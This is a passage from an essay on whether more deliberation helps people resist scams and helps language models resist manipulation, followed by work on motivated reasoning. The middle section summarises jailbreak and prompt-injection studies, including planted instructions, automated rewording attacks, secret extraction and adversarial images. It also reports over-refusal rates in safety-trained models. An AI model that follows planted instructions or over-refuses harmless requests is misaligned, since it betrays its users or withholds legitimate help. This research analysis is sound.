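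On average, participants got 68% right. The time limit lowered d', which measures how well people tell the two kinds of email apart, from 1.19 to 1.00, and explained about 3% of the variation. For someone with no bias toward either answer, that is a drop from 72% to 69% correct, or about one email in the set. CRT scores, available for 112 participants, correlated at 0.26 with d'. Working memory and self-control did not predict performance. Jones and colleagues conclude that their results partly support Take Five, a British government campaign that urges people to stop and think before handing over money or personal data, but that thinking may be only a small factor.

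The emails that fooled most participants appeared to come from FedEx, Amazon and PayPal, and had the right logos and layout. Most participants also rejected two legitimate emails that were badly formatted. Because they were judging by appearance, looking longer at a good copy would not have helped them much.

Tjostheim (2022), in *Phishing, Data-Disclosure and The Cognitive Reflection Test*, came closer to measuring real losses with three national surveys in Norway, of 1,148, 1,405 and 1,290 people. Between 12% and 15% of respondents said that someone had misused their payment card or stolen their identity in the past year. For each additional correct CRT answer, the odds of this were 0.68 times as high in one survey and 0.75 times as high in the other two, after allowing for age and other characteristics. At an odds ratio of 0.75, one more correct answer corresponds to a drop in risk from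 14% to about 11%. People with more education did not have lower odds.

That is a substantial difference, but the question didn't mention phishing. Criminals can steal card details from a shop's database without the cardholder making any mistake, and counting these cases probably makes the link with the CRT look weaker than it is. But careless answering could make the link look stronger, as in the headline studies. Tjostheim also acknowledges that he can't check whether respondents reported honestly or looked up the answers to the puzzles.

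### Threats and windfalls

Time pressure may matter more for some frauds than for others. Lyu and colleagues recruited 170 people through the Chinese messaging service WeChat and showed them 16 situations, half of them fraudulent. Each situation either promised a gain or threatened a loss, and half of the participants had a time limit for each one.

People with the limit were worse at telling fraud from legitimate messages (eta squared = 0.045), but only when the fraud threatened a loss. The limit made no significant difference for frauds that promised a gain. Overall, people were also worse at recognising frauds that threatened a loss (d' = 0.88) than those that promised a gain (d' = 1.22).

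Lyu and colleagues explain this by the strength of the clues. People can reject an unexpected windfall at once because it is suspicious in itself, but a message about a problem with their bank account could easily be real, so it takes more thought to judge. They cite a study by Grazioli in which people who correctly identified a fraudulent website had noticed fewer suspicious details than people who were fooled, apparently because they stopped looking after finding a decisive one. If so, the amount of analysis is a poor guide to its quality.

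The experiment had only four fraudulent situations of each type, though, so one unusual item could have produced the difference, and the evidence that time pressure affected the two types differently is modest (p = 0.026). The time limit was also about as long as the unhurried group's average time, so most people could have answered at their normal speed. But the instructions warned that missing an answer could affect payment, and the hurried group reported feeling more pressure, so stress may have caused the harm rather than a lack of time to think. The distinction matters little to scammers, who can use threats and deadlines to create stress and limit the time to think.

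### Victims who say they thought hard

The evidence so far suggests that careful thinking helps a little. The main evidence against this comes from *The psychology of scams* (2009), which psychologists at the University of Exeter prepared for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer agency. Scam victims reported putting more effort into analysing scam offers than non-victims did, and victims often seemed to know a lot about the subject of the scam. The psychologists warned that urging people to read scam material more carefully could be counterproductive.

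The finding about effort rests on only about 35 people who had fallen for a scam or come close. The Exeter team sent one questionnaire to a panel of research volunteers and got 103 usable replies, 11% from victims and 9% from "near-victims" who had almost responded to a scam. They delivered a second questionnaire to a thousand households in two Somerset towns and got 116 usable replies, 10% from victims and 3% from near-victims.

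The measure of effort is also doubtful. The first effort scale seems to consist of questions about whether people read most scam offers thoroughly, whether such offers interested them, and whether detecting a fake was an intellectual challenge "for me", which could mean either that it was enjoyable or that it was hard. These questions cover interest and habit, not how hard anyone thought about the scam that caught them. In the second questionnaire, answers to the four effort questions were only weakly related, with a reliability of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team's own minimum was 0.65.

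Victims agreed more than non-victims with almost everything on the questionnaire, and effort was one of the smaller differences. Effort explained 12% of the variation in the first sample and 9% in the second, while trust in the sender's authority explained 46% and 35%. In the first sample, effort differed clearly between non-victims and near-victims, but the difference between victims and non-victims was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

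The Exeter team's explanation is that scams draw victims in, while many non-victims throw the letters away without a second glance. The near-victims' answers fit the idea that scams draw people in. Like the victims, they had engaged with the offer, and the two groups didn't differ reliably in how much effort they reported. Near-victims should have reported more effort than victims if careful analysis had protected them, and less if it had made people more likely to fall for the scam. But with about twenty people in the two groups combined, only a huge difference would have shown up.

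When the researchers first discuss the result, they write that non-victims "no doubt include" people who discard scams at once. In their recommendations, they say that non-victims in general "discard scams virtually unread". This is plausible, and probably true of many people, but the questionnaires didn't ask what anyone had done with the scam letter.

The study doesn't show that thinking hard makes people fall for scams. People who throw a scam letter away have no reason to analyse it, so victims would report more effort than non-victims even if analysis made everyone who tried it less likely to be fooled. To find out whether analysis helps, researchers would have to compare people who engaged with the same scam more or less carefully.

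The claim about knowledge is weaker still, because it comes from interviews, mainly with victims, with no comparison group of non-victims. But it needn't conflict with Kelley and colleagues' finding that knowledge protects people, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing the signs of a fake website helps you recognise one, but knowing that Spain has famous lotteries makes a letter about a Spanish lottery win more believable. Similarly, someone who follows horse racing may already suspect that trainers have inside information to sell.

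### How well laboratory tasks predict losses

Participants in a detection task know that some of the items are fake, which may make them unusually alert. Jones and colleagues say their task may exaggerate people's accuracy for this reason. But the task may also make the judgement harder, because participants have to imagine being the recipient, whereas a real recipient knows whether they are expecting a parcel.

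Knowing the purpose of a study can also change who does well. Tjostheim describes an experiment by Petraityte and colleagues in which 100 students and university staff assessed QR codes. Among participants who did not know what the study was about, those with higher CRT scores were less likely to follow the link in a fake code, but the scores made no significant difference among those who knew. Being reflective may help less when the experimenter has already made people suspicious.

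The Exeter team tested the effect of context by posting 10,000 mock prize letters. Half of the envelopes had a letter explaining the research on top, and the other half had the mock scam on top. A bigger prize slightly raised people's stated intention to respond when they knew from the start that it was research, but made no overall difference when they saw the scam first. People's calm judgements about what would tempt them were therefore a poor guide to what did, although even the unprepared group answered the questionnaire after learning the truth, and fewer than one in ten of all recipients replied.

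People who are worse at spotting fraud in a test can still report less of it in real life. Older people were worse at telling fake websites from real ones in Kelley and colleagues' representative sample (a correlation of −0.27), yet older respondents in all three Norwegian surveys were less likely to report card misuse or identity theft. They may shop online less, fail to notice thefts, or be more cautious about whom they deal with.

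Real losses are hard to measure because close to 90% of fraud victims never report the crime, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*. The article quotes a commentary by Stanley and Smith of Temple University, who want researchers to study scams as they unfold instead of profiling people at risk. Someone who would easily spot a fake bank email at a desk may click on it while ill or in the middle of buying a house. The correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 from detection tasks are therefore best read as evidence about one skill that helps, and they don't measure how much money it saves.

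### Judging the sender and judging the offer

One of the Exeter team's interviewees was told he had won a foreign lottery. When the supposed agent asked for money, he objected that lotteries don't tax winnings. The agent replied that residents of Spain wouldn't have to pay. The man didn't know Spanish law, so this seemed feasible to him, and he sent about £780. His sons and the Spanish embassy told him it was a known scam, but he made two more payments and lost over £5,000 in all.

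This man found a real flaw in the story, but he asked the scammer about it and judged the answer by whether it sounded possible. In much of the thinking that victims describe, they likewise assume the offer is real and ask whether its terms make sense, so their reasoning depends on facts the scammer has supplied.

People can reason soundly in this way and still lose money. Another interviewee spent £10 on a premium-rate call to claim a prize, which turned out to be a cheap MP3 player, and then had to decide whether to pay about £2.50 for delivery. The mistake was making the call. Once the £10 was gone, the sensible question was whether the player was worth £2.50, and it probably was.

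Some victims knew that the offer was probably a scam and treated it as a long-odds gamble. Suppose a letter asks for £20 to release a prize of £100,000. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of being paid is better than 1 in 5,000. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the letter is a scam puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, so the expected winnings are £100 for a £20 stake. The arithmetic is correct, but the scammer chose the size of the prize and could just as easily have promised £1 million. Larger promised prizes are less likely to be paid, and a calculation that keeps the probability fixed will favour paying whenever the promised prize is large enough.

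Asking whether the sender is genuine differs from thinking about the offer, because the answer can come from a source the scammer doesn't control. You can ring the bank on the number printed on your card, or ask a relative. A person can spend hours thinking about an offer without making a check like this, even though it would settle the matter. Scammers seem to understand that outside checks can expose them, which is why bogus lottery letters so often tell winners to keep the news confidential. Some victims also avoided the subject with family and friends, almost as if they feared what they would hear.

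Checking also works better early. The lottery victim got the right answer from two independent sources, but only after he had sent the £780, and stopping then would have meant accepting that it was lost.

The easiest defence is not to engage at all. Someone who never pays a fee to collect a prize doesn't need to find the flaw in a particular letter, and can't be worn down by a scammer's good answers. This is pure response bias, because it means rejecting genuine and fake offers alike. It would be a bad policy for news, but people lose almost nothing by applying it to prize letters, because hardly any are genuine. Ignoring threats is riskier, since banks do sometimes ring about real fraud, but hanging up and calling back on a known number works whether the call is real or fake.

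The Exeter team recommend something similar when they suggest teaching people to recognise scams at a glance. They also point out that people taught this way learn to recognise particular kinds of scam, so a new kind is likely to do disproportionately well. A rule about what to do, such as never moving money at the request of someone who rang you, should protect people from new scams better than a list of what scams look like. None of these studies tested such a rule against real attempts at fraud.

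## Whether more reasoning helps language models resist manipulation

Extra time to think protected people a little from false headlines and fake websites, and it may have most helped those who knew what to look for. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can vary how much a model reasons while keeping everything else the same.

More reasoning cut the success rate of some attacks on some models to nearly zero, but turning on reasoning made other models comply with more harmful requests. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the model has a clear rule to reason about.

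### Teaching a model its own rules

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a training method meant to supply such rules. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that earlier models failed partly because they had to answer immediately and partly because they had never seen the rules they were supposed to follow. Developers had used written rules to judge answers, then trained models on those judgments, so the models had to infer the rules from examples.

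Deliberative alignment has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. They show it many requests, each with the relevant safety rules attached, and collect its reasoning and answers. Because the model can read the rules, its reasoning refers to them. A second model that also has the rules scores the results, and the developers discard the bad ones.
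3. They remove the rules from the requests and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers anyway, so it has to supply the rules from memory.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning further, again with scores from a model that can read the rules.

In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher for a way to pay that the police couldn't trace to him. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the message in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the relevant policy and refused.

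In its safety report for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers directly. The share of safe answers to difficult harmful requests rose from 71.3% with GPT-4o to 92% with o1. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look alarming, the share answered rose from 92.4% to 94%. Based on both results, d' rises from about 2.0 to 3.0, so o1 was better at telling the two kinds of request apart and hadn't just become warier.

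On requests that included images, o1 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than GPT-4o did, with a d' of about 3.5 compared with about 2.3. It gave unsafe answers slightly more often (4% compared with 1%), but it refused only 4% of the harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused 52%.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from reasoning, because the two models differed in many ways and o1 had both learned the rules and practised applying them. Its advantage may resemble that of the people who remembered more warning signs of fake websites. As in that study, the test was built around what the learners had been taught, since OpenAI's graders judged o1 by the company's own policies. This is fairer for a model than for people, because a policy defines what the model should refuse, but the test can't show whether the policy is good.

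In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations, which helps if the manual is right and the person shares its aims. He also points out that the tests used jailbreaks designed against models without this training. Jailbreak designers can adapt to a model that checks its rules.

Later work has found that models trained with this method keep some of their earlier behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write out safety reasoning, then trained six smaller models to imitate it. Larger and safer teacher models did not reliably produce safer student models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, often to requests they handled safely more than half the time over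 repeated trials.

These harmful answers were statistically closer to what the student would have written before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers and chose the one least like the untrained student's, attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three collections of attacks. They checked that the models were still useful by asking them maths and general knowledge questions, which wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests that look alarming.

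### Giving one model more time

A team at OpenAI isolated the effect of the amount of reasoning in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models, and varied the models' reasoning effort with the same setting that improves their performance in general. The researchers did not train the models on the attacks or, in the text experiments, warn them about the attacks.

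In the simplest experiments, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In one chain of thought, the model considered answering 42 as the block suggested, then noticed that the suggestion was inside the part it had to ignore, and multiplied 66 by 53 instead.

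Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as reasoning increased. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't multiply its answer by seven as the attack instructed, so the attack failed. A little more reasoning let it follow the instruction, and still more let it recognize that it shouldn't. A weak model can therefore look resistant even if it can't recognize manipulation.

Results were similar for instructions planted in web pages. The researchers asked the models factual questions and gave them a page that contained both the answer and instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning, the planted instructions failed in most settings.

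More reasoning probably did improve discrimination on these tasks, which required the model to tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. Being more suspicious of all instructions would not help a model do multiplication. The extra reasoning also generally made these models more accurate when nobody was attacking them.

The experiments on harmful requests are less conclusive. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and scored each model by the worst tenth of its responses. The score improved almost steadily with more reasoning, but a model that refused every request would have got a perfect score.

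They also asked 40 people to get o1-preview to break its rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, roughly 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time on the lowest level and 19% on the highest. Extra reasoning helped the model more than extra time helped people judging headlines, though persistent attackers still got through. Again, the numbers would look the same if the model were just refusing more requests in general.

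Long reasoning is not a sign of safety in any particular case. Except at the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long than when it reasoned for a typical length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Hard cases may also cause both the long reasoning and the failure, just as people may take longer over a headline when they can't tell whether it is true. Attackers can exploit both short and long reasoning. Some inputs made o1-mini reason less and so fall for more attacks, while others made a model waste effort on distractions.

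### Clear rules and unclear requests

More reasoning helped little when it was unclear whether a request was harmful. In another experiment, Zaremba and colleagues had an AI attacker reword harmful requests and learn from each failure, for up to 25 attempts. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the defending model reasoned.

The attacker tended to remove the obvious harmful purpose from the request, often leaving a question that people ask for innocent reasons. Answering it may have broken no rule, but the automatic grader counted the answer as a success for the attacker if it gave information relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies. Their explanation is plausible, since even human judges often disagreed about such answers, although it is also convenient for a company testing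 its own models.

They compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time can help a judge apply a clear law more reliably, but it can't clarify a vague one. An instruction to ignore a marked block gives the model all the information it needs to catch the trick, just as the bat-and-ball problem gives people all they need to solve it. A request for information that could be used for good or bad ends is more like a headline, because the model can't work out who is asking or why by thinking longer.

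Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models that anyone can download. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, they tested 12 of these models with thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When a model reached its budget, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. When it tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

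The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. It kept a secret despite attempts to extract it in about 60% of cases with the smallest budget and about 80% with the largest. But extra reasoning made little difference to how harmful requests were handled. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused around 70% of them at every budget.

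Here too, the models did better with more reasoning when the prompt told them exactly what to do, such as not to follow any other instructions in the data. For harmful requests, they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the ambiguity of many harmful requests limits how much reasoning can help.

Their method resembles making people wait before they answer, which did not reliably increase reflection in Isler and Yilmaz's experiments. Forcing these models to continue evidently helped them, perhaps because a model can only continue by writing more, whereas a person who has to wait can daydream. But part of the gain may come from how badly the models did with the smallest budget, since cutting a model off after 100 tokens can interrupt it before it has worked out what the task is.

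These measures are also weaker tests of discrimination than the maths tasks were. The score for planted instructions is the share that the model ignored, so a model that had become worse at following any instruction would also score well. The benefit of longer reasoning reverses when attackers can see or exploit the reasoning itself, because a secret or harmful detail has more chances to appear in a longer chain of thought.

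### When the model can't see the attack properly

Images were another exception. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on 200 pictures that other researchers had slightly distorted to make models misidentify them. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate only from about 46% at the start to 39% at the highest level.

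McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation at the time of answering helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. To apply a rule such as "ignore the text in this image", a model has to perceive the image well enough to know what the rule applies to. More reasoning doesn't help if the attack has distorted what the model perceives, because the model then reasons about the wrong thing.

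One of their examples is a distorted picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. They ran the same reasoning model with two versions of its image-processing component, the original and one trained on distorted images. With the second, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. With the original, it mentioned the snout four times, stated that the insect didn't have one, and gave the wrong answer.

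To test the hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues compared three related models, one with little or no training against image attacks, one with a moderate amount, and one with a lot. The attacker could see inside each model and adjusted the image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers then strengthened the defence by adding to the prompt an instruction that contradicted the attacker, repeated up to five times.

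Against large distortions, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the best-trained model. The average rose only from 6.7 to 9.2 for the moderately trained model and from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller distortions, closer to those the moderately trained model had seen in training, that model's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2, while the untrained model still gained very little.

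This is good evidence that a model's training affects how much an explicit rule helps it. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because repeating an instruction in the prompt adds computation but no reasoning.

McDonald and colleagues also compared answers with and without a chain of thought on the 200 distorted pictures, with 30 possible labels for each. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% in the best-trained model, from 56% to 65.5% in the moderately trained one, and from 38% to 44.5% in the untrained one. They report a significant benefit only for the two trained models. But the untrained model's gain missed their strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.042), and 200 pictures are too few to distinguish a gain of 6.5 points from one of 9.5.

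Two much larger models without this training fit the hypothesis better. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B by 10.5 points on undistorted pictures but by only 5 on distorted ones. For Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, the gains were 5 points on undistorted pictures and 0.5 on distorted ones. The model from the weevil example, which can reason for thousands of tokens, improved significantly only with the specially trained image component. These gains are all in accuracy at naming what the picture shows, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain them.

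The hypothesis is consistent with the human evidence that deliberation depends on relevant knowledge or skill. It also predicts that those already best at resisting manipulation gain the most from thinking, which isn't obviously true of people. Being reflective seemed to add little in one of Kelley and colleagues' samples of IT workers. But McDonald and colleagues chose attacks hard enough that even the best-trained model had room to improve, and human experts might also benefit from reflection when facing equally difficult fakes.

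### Switching thinking on and off

Users can turn the chain of thought on or off in many recent models. Both modes use the same trained model, so comparing them avoids most of the problems of comparing o1 with GPT-4o. In 2026, several groups compared the two modes on harmful requests, and most found that thinking made models less safe.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, tested three small models that accept images as well as text. On 384 difficult harmful requests, the attack success rate was 14 to 22 percentage points higher with thinking on than with it off. Requests that succeeded in only one mode did so with thinking on about four to six times as often as with it off.

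The thinking mode also refused far fewer harmless requests, so the evidence that deliberation does harm may be weaker than it looks. The rates below are rough estimates derived from Wang and colleagues' combined scores.

| Model | Attack success, thinking off → on | Harmless requests refused, off → on | d', off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35% → 55% | 13% → 4% | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% → 54% | 16% → 2% | 1.5 → 1.9 |
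| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% → 50% | 16% → 6% | 1.3 → 1.5 |

With thinking on, the models showed a large change in response bias: they were more likely to comply with every kind of request. But they were no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The small rises in d' suggest they may even have been slightly better at it, though I wouldn't read much into them, because the harmful and harmless requests come from different collections and a safe answer isn't always a refusal.

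That change still helps an attacker who wants a harmful answer, but the remedy is different. A model that can't recognise harmful requests needs to learn how, whereas one that recognises them but complies too readily needs a stricter threshold.

Wang and colleagues' tests of existing defences suggest that thinking can help a model apply a warning selectively. One defence, AdaShield, adds a protective prompt to the request. With this prompt and thinking off, the smaller Qwen model refused about four fifths of the harmless requests and the larger one about two thirds. With thinking on, both refused fewer than a quarter, but they also let through many more harmful requests, so neither mode was clearly better. The difference between modes was smaller in the Gemma model.

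*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes on text alone in four sizes of Qwen3. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the next, and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the third. In the largest, Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 18.3% to 20.0%, which could be due to chance. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test for needless refusals, so the increase in unsafe answers may reflect the same general shift towards compliance.

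The researchers also reworded the harmful requests in 20 styles. Turning thinking on or off made little difference against the most effective style for each model, which succeeded 98% to 99% of the time with thinking on and 93% to 95% with it off.

The harm from thinking varies a lot with the test. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses* reports a much larger gap for the same Qwen3-8B:

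In a 2026 paper, 52.0% of one model's responses were safe with thinking on, compared with 75.6% with thinking off. For Pangu-Embedded-7B, the figures were 75.0% and 99.8%. The paper suggests that every step of reasoning gives an attacker another opportunity to convince the model. That may be right, but the figures alone can't show whether the models were persuaded or were just generally ready to comply.

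Less thinking is not always safer either. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), attacks on the model R1-Onevision succeeded 69.1% of the time with its normal reasoning, 57.8% with shortened reasoning, and 62.0% with its reasoning suppressed.

A model may also keep deliberating when its thinking mode is off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that, with thinking off, models with both modes gave longer answers than models trained only to answer directly, and still used some phrases typical of reflection. Comparing a model with thinking on and off may therefore understate the effect of reasoning, just as experiments with a mild deadline may understate the effect of deliberation in people.

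More reasoning protected o1-preview, but switching reasoning on made these models less safe. One likely reason is that the models were trained to use reasoning differently. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reasoning models without safety training prioritize solving the problem, whether or not it is harmful. This would explain why they rarely refuse harmless requests and often comply with harmful ones. OpenAI's models had also learned to use their reasoning to check rules.

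The comparison is also weak because the models and tasks differed. The open models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Zaremba and colleagues found their clearest benefits on tasks with explicit rules, while the on/off studies used harmful requests. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the type of task matters by itself, because the same open models improved on planted instructions but not on harmful requests.

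### Refusing more or judging better

Training reasoning models to reason about safety can make them less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it can easily make them refuse harmless ones too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both were better than the original at refusing harmful requests whose purpose the model had to piece together from fragments. But they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which include questions like how to kill a frozen computer process, while the original refused only 1.6%.

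Other methods fall on either side of this trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared how often several of them refused harmful and ordinary requests. SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection, while R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones as well.

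More varied training seems to improve models' judgement of which requests are harmful. *Reasoning Structure Matters* trained models to assess whether a request was harmful before responding to it. Models trained on 500 examples refused too many harmless requests, but with 3,000 examples needless refusals almost disappeared and the models remained about as safe. The researchers suggest that the larger set showed the models a wider range of harmful and harmless requests, so they learned to tell the two apart. This fits both the RICH hypothesis and the human evidence that knowing what to look for matters more than taking longer.

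*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for exploring harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then returning to a safe answer. The resulting model refused fewer harmless requests than an earlier safety-trained model and better resisted attacks aimed at its reasoning. Practice at considering harmful interpretations may help models much as training on common errors of judgement helped people.

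Simply telling a model to think works no better than telling a person to. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to requests for models from four families. Needless refusals changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others. The content of the models' safety training mattered far more. Models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal itself, answered many more harmless requests that looked harmful.

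One reason may be that reasoning seldom changes a model's answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these models work, describes evidence that reflection mostly confirms an answer the model has already reached. Training on examples that contain reflection still helps, because it makes the first answer more accurate. Bago and De Neys found something similar in people, who more often started with the right answer to a logic problem than corrected a wrong one.

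That evidence comes mainly from reasoning tasks rather than attacks, but it suggests that a model's first assessment of a request deserves as much attention as the length of its reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* proposes training models to make the safety decision before their chain of thought begins. In some settings, the trained models still refuse a noticeable number of harmless requests.

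## When reasoning defends what someone already believes

Reflection that only confirms a first answer wastes some effort but does little harm. But psychologists have long suspected that careful thinking can make people more wrong, because they use it to protect beliefs they want to keep.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards the conclusion a person wants rather than the accurate one. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only if they can find reasons that would look acceptable to an outsider. They search their memory and the evidence for such reasons, and the conclusion they want biases the search.

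If so, people who are good at finding reasons should also be good at keeping their beliefs. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reported evidence for this in 2013. Liberals and conservatives with high CRT scores disagreed more about a piece of politically charged evidence than those with low scores did.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that it makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, even though everyone suffers when policy rests on false beliefs. One voter's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy, so that voter is no worse off for being wrong about the facts. But people who disagree with friends and colleagues can lose trust, reputation and even work. Kahan and colleagues call forming beliefs this way identity-protective cognition. They expect it only on the few questions where a person's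 answer has come to signal which group they belong to, and point out that Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacteria.

People may instead disagree about such questions because many of them don't understand the evidence. In that case, the political gap should be smaller among people who reason well, whereas Kahan's explanation implies that it should be larger.

### The skin cream and the handgun ban

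To test this, Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. In one version, researchers had given a new cream to some patients with a skin rash but not to others, and counted how many in each group got better or worse. Participants saw the four counts below and had to work out whether the cream made the rash more likely to get better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
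|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. Users did worse, since about 75% of them got better, compared with 84% of non-users. The raw counts suggest that the cream works, because 223 users got better, about three times as many as got worse and more than twice the number of non-users who got better. These comparisons are misleading because rashes often clear up on their own and far more people used the cream than didn't. Kahan and colleagues also made a version with the two column headings swapped, so that the same numbers showed the cream helping.

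Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, note that relying on the raw counts is worse than guessing. Numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, helped a lot. Kahan and colleagues measured it with nine problems, including the three from the CRT. On the skin-cream question, only 48% of people in the top half of the scale answered correctly, compared with 75% of those in roughly the top tenth.

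Other participants saw the same four numbers, but labeled as counts of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns and where crime had fallen or risen. This time, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right. Among liberal Democrats, the more numerate did better than the less numerate when the table showed that bans reduced crime, but hardly any better when it showed that bans increased it. Among conservative Republicans, the pattern was reversed.

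Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more often people found the right answer when it suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points for someone who solved three of the nine numeracy problems and 45 points for someone who solved seven. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream. The theory depends on the 20-point increase in the gap, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4 to 36 points.

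The proposed mechanism is selective effort. People accept a welcome answer after a glance at the table but look harder when the answer is unwelcome, and the numerate ones then work out the proportions. If so, the errors came from people who skipped the arithmetic, and nobody reasoned their way to a false conclusion. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) similarly argues that the mechanism involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning.

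Extra thinking could make a manipulator's flattering lie more convincing if wanting a conclusion distorts the thinking itself. But if people just fail to check claims they like, extra thinking would help as long as they applied it to those claims too.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team in Australia that replicated it, along with six papers that failed to and three with mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that replications failed because they used small samples of whoever was available. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. Each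 participant saw the original study's numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped about equally whether the answer suited them (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110). The difference was 0.002 (p = 0.94), whereas it should be clearly positive if better reasoners are more biased.

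On gun control alone, numeracy seemed to reduce the bias, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.089). People in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for people in the upper half. Only about 470 people saw the gun-control table, so this comparison is weak evidence against Kahan's prediction. The result for all five topics together is much stronger evidence.

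Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk and found that numeracy increased bias when they classified people by what they had said about gun control beforehand, but not when they classified them by political identity. This could mean that numerate people were defending a specific belief rather than their group membership. However, Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern with prior beliefs and did not find it (p = 0.80). Yu and Opfer's positive finding is also less secure because they registered their analysis plan only after analysing the first 429 responses.

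Their most useful result was that accuracy was 75% higher when they replaced the table with a line of fixed length for each group, shaded to show the share of good and bad outcomes. The lines helped whether the data supported or contradicted people's politics. Many of the errors therefore came from difficulty with proportions rather than from any wish to get the answer wrong.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) shows that it can be hard to tell whether a replication has succeeded. Stagnaro and colleagues consider it mixed. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, three of whom worked on the replication, consider it a failure in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021).

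All these studies compare people who differ in ability. Strömbäck and colleagues also varied how much time people had to think. They gave about 1,200 Swedes similar tables on the effects of gender quotas and refugees, with either 45 seconds per table or no time limit. The limit cut the median time from 56 seconds to 32.
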